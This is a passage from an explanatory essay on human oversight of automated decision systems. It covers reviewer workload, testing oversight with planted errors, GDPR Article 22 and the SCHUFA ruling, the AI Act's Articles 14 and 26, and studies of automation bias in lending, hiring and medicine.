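| Compare age, income and debts with the application form | 20 seconds | Yes, along with reading the score |
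| Compare the stated income with payslips | 1 minute | Only if she does almost nothing else |
| Write down the reasons for an override | 2 minutes | No |
| Form her own view of the file before she sees the score | 5 minutes | No |
| Review everything and ask the applicant about anything unclear | 10 minutes | No |

The clerk has time to notice that someone entered the wrong age, but not to find out that an applicant missed two payments because he was in hospital, the kind of case where the bank might most want a person. She also can't form her own view before seeing the score, although Sterz and colleagues mention this as a way to keep the score from influencing her judgement. Each written override takes the time she would spend on almost two other files.

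A ten-minute review of every file would limit her to 42 per shift. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload but sensibly gives no number, because the number depends on the check. A deployer should choose the check first and then calculate the workload.

The clerk doesn't have to divide her time equally. If she spends 20 seconds on most files, she can review 29 of them for ten minutes each. She might pick the 20 with the lowest confidence scores and nine at random from the other 380. Suppose the software gives wrong results with high confidence scores in 5% of those 380, or 19 files a day, and the errors don't show at a glance. The random reviews will find one about every two days. After 20 shifts, she will have found about nine of the 380 errors made in that time. The bank can then estimate the error rate and investigate, which is enough for systemic oversight but too late for nearly all the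 applicants affected.

An average can also hide how little time some cases get. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* guidance describes a hiring process in which a manager carefully weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but may reject another with one click because of a low score. If a manager with 400 applications and the same 63-second average spent ten minutes on each of the 40 most promising, she would have just over three seconds for each of the rest. Reporting only the average would conceal this, so a deployer should report the time spent on refusals separately.

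### Testing the arrangement

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight works. An auditor can go through a checklist, which might include a stop button and adequate training for the overseer. This is quick, but an organisation can pass without its overseers ever catching an error. Researchers can instead run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and record whether they detect bad results, intervene when necessary and correct them properly. Experiments give real evidence, but they are expensive and require specialists, and their results may not apply well to a different workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

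Planted errors are a fairly simple experiment. AESIA recommends that designers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong results. In its example, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the correct dose. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. The EDPS is more permissive and recommends regular planted errors as long as they don't impair operators' performance or affect the public. A bank could add invented applicants to the clerk's normal queue, so no real applicant would receive a wrong answer. At the hospital, invented scans would take radiologists' time away from urgent patients, so a separate test seems wiser.

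The count of errors caught is not enough by itself. Suppose a clerk reviews 400 files, 20 of them with planted errors, and catches 18 of the errors. If she also overrides 76 of the 380 sound results, only 18 of her 94 overrides are right. Twenty planted errors are also a small sample, so her true detection rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 99%. The bank would need to repeat the test or pool the results of several clerks. It should also run the test at the normal pace, since someone who catches every error at ten minutes per file may catch very few in 63 seconds.

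Override records are easier to collect because they come from everyday work, but a high override rate and a low one can both be a warning. The EDPS considers a system that needs frequent intervention unfit for use until its makers have dealt with the risks. The British regulator advised organisations in 2019 to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed the cases. To interpret either rate, somebody has to check whether the decisions were right. The EDPS gives the example of checking a 10% sample of the logs that includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. For the bank, that would be 40 files per shift, which would take another clerk almost a full day at ten minutes each. The bank also cannot use repayments to check whether a refusal was right, because refused applicants have no loan to repay.

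The EDPS also recommends testing operators periodically without the system. Clerks who have forgotten how to assess loans by hand are unlikely to recognise a bad score.

All these tests have limits. People plant the errors they can think of, so a good result is little evidence that a clerk would catch a fault nobody foresaw. People also don't always agree on what counts as a fault. A tester knows whether an insulin dose is wrong, but there are several definitions of a fair loan decision, and no decision can satisfy them all. Planted errors also test the clerk more than her employer. She may catch every one in an exercise and still keep quiet about a real fault because halting the software would ruin her manager's monthly figures. A rehearsal in which she stops all lending would show whether the bank can cope, but not whether it would forgive her for a false alarm on a busy day.

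Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often to repeat the tests, for instance after an update or a change of staff. They warn that, with hindsight, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement as the best possible. A deployer can guard against this by deciding before the test which results would make it hire more people or withdraw the system.

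## What the law requires of providers and deployers

Planted errors, random reviews and workload limits are mostly recommendations, not legal duties. The legal duties are shorter and vaguer, and some are older than the AI Act. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 documents from around the world on people's role when public bodies use algorithms. Twenty-three are laws or bills, and eight are official guidance. The other ten concern American software that estimates the risk of crime or child neglect. Green sorts the documents into three approaches, starting with the least demanding.

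Twenty laws and bills restrict "solely" automated decisions. The best-known restriction is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Kenya and South Africa also forbid such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but protect the people they affect. Twelve of the twenty explicitly let people ask for a human to review an automated decision about them.

Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. The 2021 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to build in specific points for human intervention when a decision is likely to have a high or very high impact, and to have a person make the final decision. Agencies may automate decisions with less impact. American courts have treated discretion more as a reason to allow software than as a limit on it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court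 let judges consider scores from COMPAS, which predicts the risk of another arrest within two years, as long as they used their discretion for each defendant.

Seven documents require "meaningful" human input. A 2020 law in Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". None defines the word precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its recommendation.

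Green found the 41 documents by searching for recent laws, scholarship, news reports and vendors' manuals, so they show the variety of rules better than how common each kind is. Even if people can oversee algorithms effectively, which Green doubts, an organisation may be able to avoid rules that take the first approach by adding a person who does almost nothing.

### What "solely" leaves open

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their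 point of view and contest the decision.

The bank therefore has two lawful ways to use its scoring software. It can have a clerk decide each application with the help of the score, in which case Article 22 may not apply. Or, if one of the exceptions applies, it can let the software decide and provide a clerk for applicants who ask for one.

The second way involves far fewer clerks. If the software refuses 2,000 applicants in a week and 2% of them ask for a review, a clerk looks at 40 files. Green objects that people must then seek help themselves after a decision has harmed them, and many lack the means or knowledge to do so.

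The first way depends on what counts as human involvement. Read literally, "solely" excludes any decision in which a person took part, even if that person is a clerk who only clicks "confirm" on every result. The applicant would then lose the right to human intervention. Green warns that such rules may encourage organisations to add superficial human approval. He also notes that a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes public uses of algorithms, such as criminal sentencing, so restrictions on "solely" automated decisions don't apply to the cases that cause the most public anger.

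European regulators tried to close this gap through guidance. In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, wrote that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture" to count as involvement. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, also said that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. This reading is sensible, but regulators' guidance does not bind courts.

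### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), addressed the gap differently in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

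Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she took the case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in her protection if the lender's refusal alone counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain how it had reached the score, and the lender might have that duty but did not have the information.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The court read "decision" broadly to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The effect on the applicant was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that producing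 a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a loan.

The CJEU treated the decision as happening at SCHUFA, where no clerk is involved, so its judgment does not depend on how carefully the lender's clerk later reads the file. A lender therefore can't take SCHUFA's scoring outside Article 22 just by having someone sign the refusal. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it.

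SCHUFA may still produce scores if one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law authorised the practice, and it had serious doubts because the relevant provision regulated only the use of scores, not their creation.

The ruling leaves some room for argument. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary website, points out, it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders behaved. Suppose one lender refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores and another refuses 600. The first clearly draws strongly on the score, but the second might not. The scoring company would then have different duties for identical scores, and could not know which applied without knowing how its customers use the scores.

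The judgment also concerned an applicant, a scoring company and a separate lender. If a bank calculates scores itself, the decision cannot be attributed to a separate scoring company, so the important question is still the older one of whether the bank's clerk is really involved in the decision. But if its clerks refuse almost everyone with a low score, the reasoning in SCHUFA would make it hard to argue that the software is merely advisory.

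The existing Article 22 still applies, but it may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised a European Commission proposal to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of digital rights groups, reported that an early draft by the member states no longer contained this change. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

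### What the provider must make possible

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers much of what the word "solely" excludes. Its oversight duties apply to *high-risk* systems even if a person makes every final decision. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as in credit scoring, hiring or remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example from their faces). Others are high-risk because they are, or are part of, a regulated product such as a medical device.

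The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as of 27 July 2026, places the main duty on the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee.

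The provider has to enable overseers to do five things:

- *Understand and monitor the system.* They must properly understand its relevant capacities and limits, and be able to detect and deal with unexpected behaviour. The bank's clerk might need to know that the software is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country.
- *Remain aware of automation bias.* This matters most for systems that make recommendations to people, as the bank's software does.
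- *Interpret the output correctly.* A clerk who mistakes a score of 60 for a 60% chance of repayment cannot judge whether it is wrong.
- *Depart from the output.* In any particular situation, they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its result.
- *Intervene or stop the system.* A stop button or similar procedure must bring it to a halt in a safe state. For the bank, this could mean that applications wait in a queue until a clerk can deal with them.

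An overseer may have all five of these abilities without using any. For example, a clerk can know about automation bias and still accept every score. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable *awareness* of the bias. On a literal reading, a provider might meet this requirement with a paragraph in the manual and a warning on the screen, neither of which would show that clerks had become less biased.

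Two other parts of Article 14 give providers considerable freedom. Providers must provide the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which makes sense for a law that covers both surgical equipment and hiring software. They can also build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer, or both. A provider might build very little into the software and instruct the bank to have two clerks check each refusal. The general design duty limits this option, because clerks cannot oversee a system effectively if its screen hides what they need to see, whatever their instructions.

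### Two people for a biometric match

The most specific rule in Article 14 requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm a remote biometric identification match before a deployer acts on it.

Requiring the two checkers to work separately reduces the number of false matches that both confirm. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second checker sees the first one's approval and trusts it, the rate stays at one in ten. The real figure will usually be somewhere in between, because two people who look alike can fool both checkers.

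The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the fields where a false match can do the most damage, since it may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. A government might reasonably drop the second check when officers have seconds to find an armed suspect, but the exception isn't limited to emergencies.

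When the police use such a system on recorded material, for instance to search old camera footage for a suspect, they also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. The word "solely" reappears here in the AI Act, with much the same uncertainty about how much a person has to do.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. Article 14 alone does not impose this duty.

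Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Employers must inform their staff and staff representatives before using such a system at work.

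Banks can meet the main monitoring duty by following the existing financial rules on internal governance. This exception covers only monitoring, so a bank still has to find competent overseers and give them authority.

It is less clear whether the bank must give them time. The clerk with 400 files a day may have a banking qualification, a training certificate and written permission to override any score. The only word in the staffing rule that could help her is "support". A regulator could reasonably decide that 63 seconds per file is not the necessary support for someone who must examine payslips. The bank could reply that Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The regulator has the better argument, because that freedom is for carrying out the provider's oversight measures, and the clerk has no time to carry them out. But the Act contains no number that would settle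 the dispute.

The Act also does not require overseers to want the right result, a condition that Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. For example, a deployer can comply with the staffing rule and still pay the clerk a bonus for working quickly.

### From the 2021 proposal to the adopted text

Much of the literature from 2021 to 2023 discusses the Commission's April 2021 proposal, so its criticisms do not always apply to the law the EU adopted in 2024. The proposal already contained the design duty and the five abilities, but several details changed.

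| Subject | Proposal of April 2021 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Overseers can "fully understand" the system's capacities and limits | Overseers can "properly understand" the relevant ones |
| Extent of the measures | As appropriate to the circumstances | In proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context |
| Stopping | A stop button or similar procedure | The same, and the system must halt in a safe state |
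| Biometric matches | Two people verify and confirm each match | Two competent people do so separately, but the law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities |
| Staffing | Competence, training and authority appear only in the preamble | Deployers have a binding duty to assign people with these qualities and to support them |

The change from "fully" to "properly" lowers the standard but makes it possible to meet, since hardly anyone fully understands a large machine-learning system, including the people who built it. The new staffing duty is a clear improvement, because under the proposal a deployer could have put an untrained person in charge of even an excellent override function.

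The changes did less to satisfy critics who doubted that people could oversee AI systems at all. In the policy brief *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023), the German economic research institute ZEW asked legislators to revise Article 14 because people often misjudge algorithmic recommendations. Laux (2023) raised similar doubts in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* and looked for an answer in institutional design. The adopted article mentions automation bias, as the proposal did, but does not require providers to show that overseers improve the results.

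### What, when and by whom

Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, described the proposal as the first general and sharply worded oversight requirement for AI in European law. She asked what must be overseen, when, and by whom. These questions are also useful for examining the adopted text, which is clearer on some of them than on others.

Under Article 14, people oversee the system in operation, including its output, to prevent harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank clerk does this when she spots a discriminatory score. Noticing that the bank is losing money on good scores may help her employer, but it is not the article's purpose. She also has no duty to ask whether the bank should score people by software at all.

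Human oversight takes place while the system is in use. Apart from the rule on biometric matches, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. A supervisor on the loop can be enough if proportionate to the risk, so the claim that the AI Act requires a human in the loop is usually too strong.

The deployer decides who oversees the system, but the overseers must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act is more specific on this point than the proposal was, but it does not require overseers to be independent of the department that profits from the system, so a bank could appoint its sales manager. It also sets no number of overseers, except for biometric matches.

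These open questions make compliance hard to inspect. Testing whether people can "effectively" oversee a system may require the kind of experiment that Langer and colleagues describe. The Commission must issue guidelines on both Article 14 and Article 26. If these specified how to measure effective oversight for a few common uses, such as credit and hiring, they would help inspectors more than another list of desirable qualities.

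### The new dates

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring and hiring software;
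- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to, such as a medical device.

As of December 2026, a bank that gives its credit clerks too little training is not breaking Article 26, though it may be breaking other laws, including the GDPR.

Many older systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a system is already on the market before the relevant date, the rules for high-risk systems apply to it only after a significant change in its design. According to the amendment's preamble, the whole type and model qualifies if one unit is on the market before that date. If a company sells its scoring software to one bank in November 2027, it can sell the same version to fifty more banks in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private banks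 have no such deadline.

This gives companies a reason to release products before December 2027 and then describe every later change as minor. Credit models need regular updates because people's incomes and debts change, but it is unclear whether retraining the same model on new data counts as a significant change in design. Much of the human oversight in private companies may depend on the answer.

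The amendment also moves machinery out of the AI Act's main regime and requires the Commission to write corresponding safety requirements into the law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the provider's duties, including those in Article 14, but the amendment does not list Article 26 among the provisions to carry over. A factory may therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign a trained overseer to a robot, even if the maker designed it for human oversight, though other workplace safety law may require one. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit specific duties of providers, including those in Article 14, where existing product law protects people at least as well.

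The general duty to teach staff about AI has also become weaker. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The training requirement for overseers in Article 26 will therefore matter more once it applies.

### Newer definitions in Britain and the United States

Other legislators have tried to define human involvement more precisely. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). A minister can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful.

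This puts the ICO's earlier guidance into law, so a bank cannot avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by having a clerk who only clicks "confirm". But the same Act no longer requires most solely automated decisions to fall under one of the old exceptions, provided that the organisation informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Organisations in Britain therefore have less need to pretend that a person took part. The strict limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

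In the United States, the rules differ by state and often by industry. A 2025 Arizona law, in force since July 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to review a claim individually before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, whether software or a colleague. This is sensible, because a patient needs the doctor to examine the case either way.

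California's privacy regulator adopted a more general definition in 2025, for rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from January 2027. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if she knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. The hiring manager who spends three seconds on each rejection would have trouble showing that she had done the required analysis. These requirements are almost exactly the three elements that Green found in policies that left "meaningful" undefined.

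## Whether people can catch a system's errors

EU and California legislators assume that reviewers with the right training and authority will notice a system's bad results and correct them. Green found a similar assumption in the policies he surveyed, and argued in 2022 that most of the evidence is against it. He calls this the first flaw of human oversight policies. The second is that if reviewers don't catch errors, a rule requiring human review makes a faulty system look safe and leaves the reviewers to take the blame.

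### From weak review to false security

Green applies the first flaw to each of the three approaches he found. A ban on "solely" automated decisions achieves little if a clerk approves every result. In his view, real discretion doesn't help much either, because people who are allowed to override an algorithm tend to do so in the wrong cases. Requiring "meaningful" review can backfire, because a clerk with authority to disagree can override the software wrongly, and explanations can make her trust wrong recommendations more. People also give extra weight to whatever the software highlights, often without noticing.

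His examples from policing and the courts show mistakes in opposite directions. London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

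The Wisconsin judgment that allowed judges to use COMPAS scores illustrates the second flaw. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, so it required a list of warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It also said that a score may inform a sentence but not determine it. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may only support a sentence the judge would have given anyway, since scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them. He thinks the court should have examined the software more closely instead of relying on judges to make up for its faults.

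Agencies can also use human review to take credit for a system and avoid blame for it. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise. When the public raised concerns, the service described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review. This made front-line staff answerable for the results, although managers and software companies had made the important choices.

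Whether the first flaw exists is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by task. Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The second flaw doesn't depend entirely on the first. Even reliable reviewers would draw attention away from the managers who chose the software, which is one reason Green wants institutions rather than individual reviewers to be the main safeguard.

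### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead to *commission errors*, in which a person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it, and *omission errors*, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A bank clerk makes a commission error if she grants a loan because of a high score, even though the payslips contradict the applicant's stated income. She makes an omission error if she never opens the payslips because the software raised no warning.

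People also reject good advice from algorithms, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. A clerk who has seen the software make one absurd mistake may start to overturn its sound scores too.

Correcting one tendency can make the other worse. If the bank tells its clerks to be more sceptical, they will probably accept fewer bad scores but also overturn more good ones. Regulators add to the pressure to overturn scores when they suspect that people who rarely disagree are rubber-stamping. Green objects that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, its owner should improve it or stop using it.

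### When review adds errors

Some simple arithmetic shows how the two tendencies combine. Suppose a system gets a share $e$ of its yes-or-no decisions wrong. Reviewers correct a share $d$ of these errors, but also wrongly override a share $f$ of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f.$$

Suppose a clerk reviews 400 loan decisions made by software, and 5% of them, or 20, are wrong. She corrects 60% of the errors, or 12, and leaves 8. She also overturns 4% of the 380 correct decisions, which adds about 15 new errors. The bank ends up with about 23 wrong decisions instead of 20, so her review raises the error rate from 5% to about 5.8%.

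Review reduces errors only if the new rate is lower than $e$:

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f < e \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{d}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

With $e$ at 5%, the right-hand side is 19, so the clerk has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one. She is only 15 times as likely. To meet the condition while still catching 60% of the errors, she would have to overturn fewer than 3.2% of the correct decisions.

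The better the software, the harder this becomes. The table keeps the same clerk and changes only the software.

| Software's error rate | How many times likelier she must be to override a wrong decision | Error rate after her review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 11.2% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 4.4% |

The reviewer nearly halves the worst system's errors but more than quadruples the best system's. If a bank improves its software without changing its review procedure, the review may cancel most of the improvement.

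Every override of a yes-or-no decision either corrects an error or creates one, so review helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 12 of about 27 are right. The bank can check this by judging whether a sample of overrides was justified, without knowing the software's overall error rate.

The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. If each error the clerk corrects would have done $k$ times as much harm as each error she creates, the condition becomes $k\,e\,d > (1-e)f$. With $e$ = 5%, $d$ = 60% and $f$ = 4%, review is worthwhile once $k$ is more than about 1.3. A missed bleed in the brain is far worse than an unnecessary second look at a scan, so a radiologist can make more mistakes than the software and still do more good than harm.

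It also assumes someone knows which decisions are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that we can't judge whether a reviewer's decision is biased without knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, a software company may define fairness by a statistical measure, while EU discrimination law depends more on context and judges' intuition. Until someone settles which standard applies, the bank or employer has no agreed values for $d$ and $f$.

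### The evidence up to 2023

In experiments published from 2019 to 2021, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked people to use risk scores to make predictions and mock pretrial decisions. The scores could make participants more accurate, but participants were bad at judging how accurate the scores were and were usually wrong when they departed from them. They also showed racial bias in how they used the scores. In the 2021 study, the scores led people to give more weight to a defendant's risk relative to other considerations. This changes how a judge balances risk against liberty even if every score is accurate, so it would not show up in an error rate.

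People's behaviour can also change after the first few months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Stevenson, in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. A short trial would have given a misleading picture of how the judges used the tool.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. The paper compared these using Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

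| Comparison | Average difference ($g$) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

One of the experiments used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, which in the formula means a higher $d$ and a lower $f$.

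The results varied greatly between experiments, and many of the participants were students or crowdworkers. The systems date from 2023 or earlier. If AI has since become better than people at more of these tasks, the last row of the table now applies more often.

The meta-analysis also uses a demanding test of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three standards, from easiest to hardest: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and *synergy*, where person and system together do better than either alone. The meta-analysis measures synergy. A radiologist who adds nothing while the software works doesn't meet that standard, but she is still useful if she can keep reading scans when it crashes.

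### Hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. The "applicants" were 528 people in Italy and Germany who did timed sums and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict the applicants' performance. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" AI used neither gender nor nationality.

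In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair AI's recommendations and 477 saw the generic AI's. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, since the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. They favoured women when working alone, favoured men with the generic AI, and showed no gender bias with the fair AI. The fair AI did not remove their existing bias by nationality.

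Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals ignored much of the AI's useful advice but were still influenced by its bias, so an employer can't take frequent overrides as proof that its staff are removing discrimination.

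In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends monitoring the decisions that people and AI reach together, instead of testing only the AI for bias.

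*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an American experiment, found much stronger deference. Its 528 participants had four minutes at a time to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with similar qualifications. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. Across 1,526 such choices, participants selected white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI's biases unless these were obvious.

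This experiment suggests that people who review one file at a time can't be expected to detect a pattern of discrimination. It is weaker evidence that the participants were careless. The four serious candidates were about equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. The discrimination appeared only across many choices, so no single choice contained an error that a participant could have found.

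Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did better in their everyday work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, software suggested candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could assess these suggestions and then search for more, or skip them and only search. The software's own lists were the least fair by gender, recruiters' lists were fairer, and the combination was the fairest.

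The comparison isn't a proper experiment, because recruiters decided when to use the suggestions, often according to how difficult the vacancy seemed. Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photos and gender, and it doesn't know who got the jobs. But the recruiters could look for candidates the software had missed, while participants in the two experiments could only choose from the list they were given and so couldn't add women whom a biased list had left out.

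### Medicine

Most medical experiments use test cases with known answers, so researchers can count errors more easily than in hiring. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

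Wrong suggestions from a system can make even experts much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real software may be wrong much less often, but radiologists might then trust it more.

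*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) provides enough detail to apply the formula. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, and then again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

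But the published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. If we treat the physicians as its reviewers, the numbers are:

- The AI was wrong in 92 cases, so $e$ is 12.5%.
- The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those 92, so $d$ is about 34%.
- They settled on a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, so $f$ is about 10%.

The physicians did better with the AI than without it, but worse than if they had copied all of its answers. Their final error rate was 17.4%. They were about three times as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one. To do as well as copying every answer, they would have had to be more than seven times as likely.

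Results from other medical studies are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists became less accurate with its help in only 32 observations, or 0.6%, and more accurate in a larger number. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which the researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The doctors were apparently not just copying the chatbot, although they might still have missed its mistakes.

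### Explanations, training and more time

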